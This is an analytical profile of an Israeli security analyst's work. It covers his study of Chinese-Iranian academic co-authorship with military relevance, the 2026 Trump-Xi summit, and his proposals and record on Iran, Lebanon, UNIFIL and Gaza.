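In *Seven Sons and Mullahs* (2025), Orion and Jacob Sanchez searched academic journals for papers that Chinese and Iranian researchers had written together. Using Data Abyss, a commercial platform built on public data, they found 20,875 joint papers published in English between 2006 and 2025. The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are seven Chinese public universities at the core of the country's military research, including the Harbin Institute of Technology. Of the joint papers, 753 (3.6 percent) had authors from one of the Seven Sons and from Iranian universities, many of which have defense links. The platform's language model did an initial screening of these papers for possible military uses, and the study presents 15 of them, or 2 percent.

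Nine of the 15 concern aerospace, missile propulsion and drones, and two each concern nuclear engineering, naval technology and cyber. Harbin accounted for 39 percent of the publications on the Chinese side, and the University of Tehran for 24 percent on the Iranian side. The number of joint papers rose from 2014, peaked in 2022 and has declined since, for reasons the authors could not explain. About 70 Iranian researchers listed one of the Seven Sons as their own institution.

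The evidence is uneven. The strongest cases are two papers, from 2023 and 2024, in which researchers from an explosives laboratory at the Beijing Institute of Technology and chemists at Iran's University of Mazandaran studied how ammonium perchlorate, the oxidizer in solid rocket fuel, breaks down when heated. Iran has an obvious use for such knowledge, since an April 2025 blast at a Bandar Abbas yard linked to the Revolutionary Guards reportedly began with badly stored perchlorate from China. Two more papers, on propulsion for underwater vehicles, had authors from Imam Hossein University, a Revolutionary Guards research center that Israel bombed in June 2025.

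Other cases are weak. Isfahan University of Technology and Harbin took part in two papers, one simulating fluid flow around square cylinders and the other examining flow around rectangular ones. The study lists the first under aerospace because it might be used in stealth aircraft, and the second under nuclear engineering because it might help cool reactor parts. The work is so similar that these categories reflect how engineers could use the results more than why anyone produced them. The same is true of papers on cooling solar cells and on scheduling tasks in cloud computing.

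Co-authorship proves that particular people at particular institutions worked together on a known subject. It can also reveal a channel through which Iran might learn things that export controls are meant to keep from it, including knowledge China first got from the West, but it can't show that either military requested, funded or used the work. Orion and Sanchez call their findings the tip of the iceberg, which may be true, since weapons scientists do not publish their best results. But they also write that the 15 papers reveal "a targeted pattern of collaboration", and papers picked for their possible military uses cannot establish that. They report no error rate for the language model and no comparison with Iran's joint research with other countries. Shipments are much better evidence of military help, and they cite a CNN report that China had sent Iran about 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate,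 enough for roughly 500 missiles.

The recommendations follow from Orion's older complaint that governments watch investments and neglect universities. He and Sanchez want governments to make research funding conditional on avoiding high-risk Chinese and Iranian universities, to map the laboratories involved so that they can be targeted with sanctions and visa bans, and to publicize some collaborations to deter others. They also urge more joint research between Israel and the United States. Some of these steps are worth taking even on modest evidence, since closer monitoring costs little, but sanctions on a university should require stronger evidence than a paper on cylinders.

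### The Washington summit, AI and chips

Trump and Xi held their second summit of 2026 at the White House on September 24. They moved ahead with new mechanisms on trade and investment and launched a dialogue on AI, but left Taiwan and the competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", as worded in People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit raises expectations for greater global stability* (2026). Orion's article of November 3, *Stability, Respect, Fairness, and Reciprocity*, takes its title from that formula and discusses what the meeting shows about the two powers and what Israel must conclude from it.

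He has written little specifically about AI, chips or export controls. In 2019 he observed that Washington was already highly sensitive to Chinese purchases in AI, robotics and semiconductors, including some with no direct military use. He expected friction over ordinary trade because the line between civilian and military uses was not fixed, and he wanted Israel to prepare controls that went beyond its 2007 law "sooner rather than later". In the 2022 debate he warned against overly broad controls, saying that Netflix and Amazon are also AI and that Israel had to be smarter than to go at the problem "with a hatchet".

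In the same debate, he said that Israel designs chips very well but has hardly any factories to make them, apart from Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat. He asked whether the Americans, who were assembling coalitions of chip-producing countries, saw Israel as a natural partner or "as a leftover for later". In December 2025 Israel joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and semiconductors.

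## What has he argued about Iran, Lebanon and Gaza?

Orion thinks that military force mostly gives Israel time, and that governments must use that time to change the politics behind its wars. He therefore criticizes Israel's government as well as its enemies. His most detailed proposals are for southern Lebanon, where he wants a small American-led mechanism instead of UN peacekeepers.

### Israel's strategy and its limits

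*Israel's Grand Strategy Ripples Begin at Home*, Orion's 2021 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, started from the "iron wall", an idea the Zionist leader Vladimir Jabotinsky set out in 1923. According to this idea, Israel's neighbors will accept it only once they lose all hope of destroying it by force. Israel therefore relied on deterrence, early warning and decisive victory. Warning gave it time to call up reservists, and a quick victory let them go back to work. Rockets later forced it to add a fourth element, the protection of civilians, which includes missile defense.

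Orion wrote that decisive victory was hard to achieve against militias that live among civilians. Israel usually settled for doing heavy damage and restoring calm because it knew that a fuller victory would demand a lot and not last long. He wrote that Israel had "decided not to decide" about the Palestinians. It had suppressed attacks so well that its leaders felt no urgency to reach a settlement, while its growing presence in the West Bank entangled the two peoples in a way that threatened Israel's Jewish and democratic character. He thought the gravest dangers were domestic, including weakening institutions and a growing share of Israelis without a modern education. According to the Hoover Institution, he also warned in a podcast about the essay that a nuclear Iran would push other countries in the region to match it.

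Orion wrote that Israel had managed to contain the threat from Gaza with barriers, missile defense and an unspoken economic arrangement with Hamas, which had become "an effective restraint" on more radical groups. That assessment has not held up, since Hamas broke through those defenses in October 2023. Orion had noticed that tolerating Hamas conflicted with Israel's long-term aim of keeping radical Islamists out of power, but he did not treat the conflict as a sign that the policy might collapse.

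### Why he made the Quds Force the main target

In *The Response to the Iranian Proxy War*, Orion (2018) placed the Quds Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, within a system of five parts. Armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas are closest to Israel. Behind them are arms factories and depots, the governments that host the groups, the organizations that fund and train them, and Iran itself, with its money, industry and science.

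Israel's wars hurt the armed groups but left alone Iran's Quds Force, which would rearm them. Iran suffered almost no harm, and its allies recovered in time for the next war. The Quds Force used the resources of a large country to build armies on Israel's borders, so Orion reasoned that damaging it would slow the recovery of all of them.

He proposed a campaign based on three principles:

- Continuity: Israel should treat its wars and the years between them as one campaign.
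- Depth: Israel should act against every part of the system, and do so before weapons reach its borders.
- Parallelism: Israel should fight the militias and the nuclear program together, with the nuclear program taking priority.

He wrote that in a war with Hezbollah, Israel could consider attacking the Lebanese government, the Assad regime in Syria and even targets in Iran. He hoped that fear of direct attack would restrain all three governments.

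The analysis explains well why Israel kept meeting rearmed enemies, but the remedy has a mixed record. An American strike killed the Quds Force's commander, Qassem Soleimani, in January 2020, but the network survived his death. On March 2, 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Hezbollah fired rockets and drones at Israel. Orion (2026) recounted in *Another Lebanon Campaign* that Hezbollah called this revenge for the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. So hitting Iran itself brought Hezbollah into the war, although the group was by then much weaker than in 2018.

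Three weeks later, The Washington Institute published an article by Orion and Michael Eisenstadt on military options for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Its subtitle, "Limitations and Imperatives", suggests they did not expect force to be a simple answer.

### From a smaller UNIFIL to none

Orion's position on the UN force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) hardened in less than two years. In August 2024, Schenker and Orion (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of Salvaging (or Ditching) UNIFIL*, accepted that Washington might try to repair the force, since there was no workable alternative on the border. The ceasefire that November created an alternative, an American-led committee to monitor the agreement.

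By May 2025 Orion wanted UNIFIL to "either adapt or disband". In The Washington Institute's *UNIFIL’s Fork in the Road*, he called closing the force perhaps the best option but doubted that diplomats could manage it. As a fallback he proposed a "UNIFIL 3.0" of at most 2,500 troops, down from about 10,000, with some of the savings going to the Lebanese army. The smaller force would keep liaison officers, observers, bomb disposal teams and a quick reaction force. It would have its own intelligence system, without local Lebanese staff, and could patrol alone and destroy any weapons it found.

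Orion misjudged the diplomacy. In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end the mission and gave the force a year to leave after its final mandate expires.

Some of his charges against UNIFIL are stronger than others. The force ran thousands of patrols but did not report the scale of Hezbollah's buildup, which is a serious failure for a monitoring force. He also wrote that Hezbollah had bribed peacekeepers, but his evidence was the testimony of captured Hezbollah fighters, who had reason to say what their captors wanted to hear.

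In The Washington Institute's *Lebanon After UNIFIL* (2026), Orion rejected warnings from officials and diplomats that UNIFIL's departure would leave a security vacuum. He argued that its most useful job, liaison between the Israeli and Lebanese armies, had already passed to the American-led committee. He wrote that Hezbollah objected only to effective foreign forces and got cover and economic benefits from ineffective ones. He also criticized Israeli soldiers for their part in dozens of serious incidents with UN personnel in a year, some with casualties. The IDF explained most of these as mistakes, but Orion saw problems of discipline and professionalism, and a shortsighted disregard for Israel's standing abroad.

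Others thought the force was worth saving. The National's *The UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon needs retooling, not discarding* (2025) argued that it could add some stability in southern Lebanon, and cited Orion's proposal for a smaller force as one way to keep it. The Middle East Institute's *UNIFIL should reset or go home* called for a more assertive force that would help the Lebanese state regain the south, secure a full Israeli withdrawal and keep Hezbollah from returning. It said Washington should block the renewal if the Security Council refused. A Dayan Center study that names Orion among the force's critics attributes some of the force's early trouble to a lack of support from both the Palestine Liberation Organization and Israel.

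The Dayan Center's point is a problem for Orion's argument, because any replacement would need the same cooperation. The American-led committee hasn't clearly done better. In January 2025 Orion wrote that the ceasefire was going "surprisingly well", and by April the Lebanese army reported that it had dismantled more than 90 percent of Hezbollah's infrastructure in the south. But Hezbollah still opened a new front in March 2026, and Orion then acknowledged gaps in the committee's monitoring.

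### The war of 2026

Two days after Hezbollah's attack, Orion called the war an opportunity for a peace agreement between Israel and Lebanon under President Trump. He was right about the diplomacy, as the two countries' ambassadors opened talks in Washington on April 14 and their governments signed a framework agreement with the United States on June 26.

He was too confident about Hezbollah's decline. In March he wrote that the group was more isolated than ever and less able to threaten the government with civil war. In June a Hezbollah member of parliament, Hassan Fadlallah, said that the authorities could enforce the agreement only by going to civil war, according to OPB's *Israel and Lebanon sign framework agreement with US* (2026). By August Orion described a Lebanese army that feared a conflict at home. He had also expected the war to hurt Hezbollah at the polls, but officials postponed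 the election due in May.

*Lebanon in the Shadow of the U.S.-Iran MOU*, from the American research organization CSIS, described the war as a disaster for Lebanon, though it too presented the diplomacy as a possible historic opportunity.

In *"Once and for All" Again?*, Orion (2026) questioned an Israeli plan for Lebanon modeled on Gaza. The army would clear residents from a strip three to four kilometers deep and raze buildings there, hold hilltops eight to ten kilometers inside Lebanon, and strike Hezbollah as far as the Litani River. The number of Israeli outposts would rise from five to eighteen. He warned that copying Gaza was risky in a larger and hillier country, that a long deployment would strain an overloaded army, and that occupying Lebanese land would strengthen Hezbollah's claim to be resisting occupation. He noted that Netanyahu and his defense minister had promised to change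 the situation "once and for all" but that neither had defined a political goal.

He also wanted Israel to spare Lebanon's army and national infrastructure as far as possible. In 2018 he had listed the Lebanese government among possible targets. By 2026 that government had banned Hezbollah's military activity, and his plan depended on its army.

### His plan for southern Lebanon

The June framework links Israeli withdrawal to the disarmament of Hezbollah, starting in "pilot zones" that the Lebanese army takes over. A security annex makes that army responsible for leading the disarmament, as Just Security explains. In August Orion proposed to build on this in four steps:

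1. The Security Council's veto powers should block any plan that simply replaces UNIFIL with another UN mission. Orion fears that Lebanon would again pass its responsibilities to outsiders.
2. The Lebanese army should take control zone by zone, dismantling Hezbollah's weapons and infrastructure as it goes. The strongholds around Nabatiyah should have priority, and further foreign aid to the army should depend on verified results.
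3. Israel should withdraw gradually as observers confirm the disarmament. It would remain ready to use force if the army failed.
4. The United States, Israel and Lebanon should form the core of a small mechanism, with other countries helping in areas such as training and engineering. Civilian observers, perhaps from a private security company, or troops from countries that all three trust would do the verifying.

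The model for the last step is the Multinational Force and Observers, which has supported the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in Sinai since 1982. Orion attributes its success to American leadership, trust between the parties and the absence of UN politics. But Egypt and Israel had already made peace when the force arrived, and Egypt's government commanded the army on its side of the border, whereas Lebanon's government does not command Hezbollah. Orion conceded in April that the conditions for a full version of such a force in Lebanon were a long way off.

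The main dispute is over whether Israel should withdraw before Hezbollah disarms. Hezbollah and its ally Amal say Israel must withdraw and stop its strikes before any talks about weapons, RTÉ reported. Hezbollah also says that existing agreements require it to disarm only south of the Litani. Orion puts disarmament first. He recognizes that Israeli operations help Hezbollah justify its weapons, but also that a withdrawal could let it rebuild its arsenal.

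About a million Lebanese were displaced by August, most of them Shia from the south. Orion wrote in April that residents of the security zones should not return or rebuild until the Lebanese government had made progress on disarmament. According to Just Security, nongovernmental organizations objected that tying their return to such milestones prolongs the displacement. Orion recognizes that the displaced people strain Lebanon's stability and that the government's legitimacy depends on getting them home, but his plan makes them wait for progress on disarmament, which they can't control.

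### The framework stalls

Lebanese troops entered the first pilot areas on July 20. They collected weapons, cleared unexploded ordnance and secured three towns, according to CSIS's *Beyond the Rome Talks*. Israel had occupied only one of the three, Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, so the trial involved very little Israeli withdrawal.

On November 3, in The Washington Institute's *Lebanon’s Framework Is Stuck in Neutral*, Orion reported that nobody had certified any of the zones. Military talks in Tampa, Florida, on October 20–22 had ended without agreement on verification, and the two sides still disagreed about who should do it. He concluded that the obstacle was political will more than the Lebanese army's abilities or foreign aid, and mainly blamed the Lebanese government for preferring to avoid confronting Hezbollah.

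A critic quoted in The New Arab's *Is Israel sabotaging the US Lebanon framework agreement before it begins?* blamed Israel. He said that Netanyahu and his ministers declared shortly after the signing that they had no intention of withdrawing, and that many Lebanese concluded that the exercise tested only their own compliance. Orion's own August article partly supports him. Orion wrote that Netanyahu wanted to avoid concessions before Israel's October election and that Israel preferred to extend the zones to places where it had no troops. Beirut is reluctant, but the evidence suggests that the Israeli government is also short of political will.

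### Gaza, zone by zone

In February 2025 Trump called for Palestinians to leave Gaza so that it could be rebuilt. In *A “Four-Zone” Plan for Gaza’s Reconstruction* (2025), Orion and Dennis Ross, a former adviser to President Barack Obama, proposed instead that most Gazans move to zones inside the Strip where aid could meet their needs. Rebuilding could then start in areas free of Hamas before the group was defeated everywhere. Arab states would contribute to security, rehabilitation and investment in those areas, but would not have to fight Hamas.

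American planning after the October 2025 ceasefire included a similar idea. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Guardian, described plans to rebuild "green zones" under Israeli and international control while "red zones" stayed in ruins. The main danger of dividing Gaza this way is that a temporary line can become permanent for the people in the red zones. In June 2026, INSS (2026) still warned against a status quo that entrenched Hamas's rule. It recommended green zones run by a civilian committee and Palestinian police if Hamas blocked gradual disarmament.

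Ross and Orion returned to the subject on October 31, 2025, urging the United States to seek a clear Security Council resolution that would let the Board of Peace, an American-led body, oversee a technocratic administration and a stabilization force. In November, the Council passed a resolution on the board and the force. Orion evidently accepts the Council's authority when Washington directs the operation, though he opposes another UN mission in Lebanon.

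### Criticism of his own government

In June 2025 Orion criticized Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza. The army had resumed its offensive on March 18, and Israel had halted humanitarian aid, which he said Hamas exploited to control the population and rebuild its forces. On May 4 the cabinet approved a plan to seize and hold the whole Strip, which he thought could amount to indefinite military control. His editors summarized his complaint as politics and ideology "sidelining national security and creating a forever war". It took American mediation to reach a ceasefire, four months after he made this criticism.

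He had made a similar charge before the war. In March 2023 the government was rushing through a judicial overhaul, its central domestic policy, which brought large protests. Orion warned that Israel's enemies were rejoicing while Iran approached nuclear capability and the risk of Palestinian escalation grew, according to an abstract on his INSS page. He publicly urged the government to stop and negotiate for the sake of national security, and said it alone would be responsible for the consequences. Hamas attacked less than seven months later. His warning was too general to count as a prediction of that attack, and it doesn't show that the overhaul caused it.
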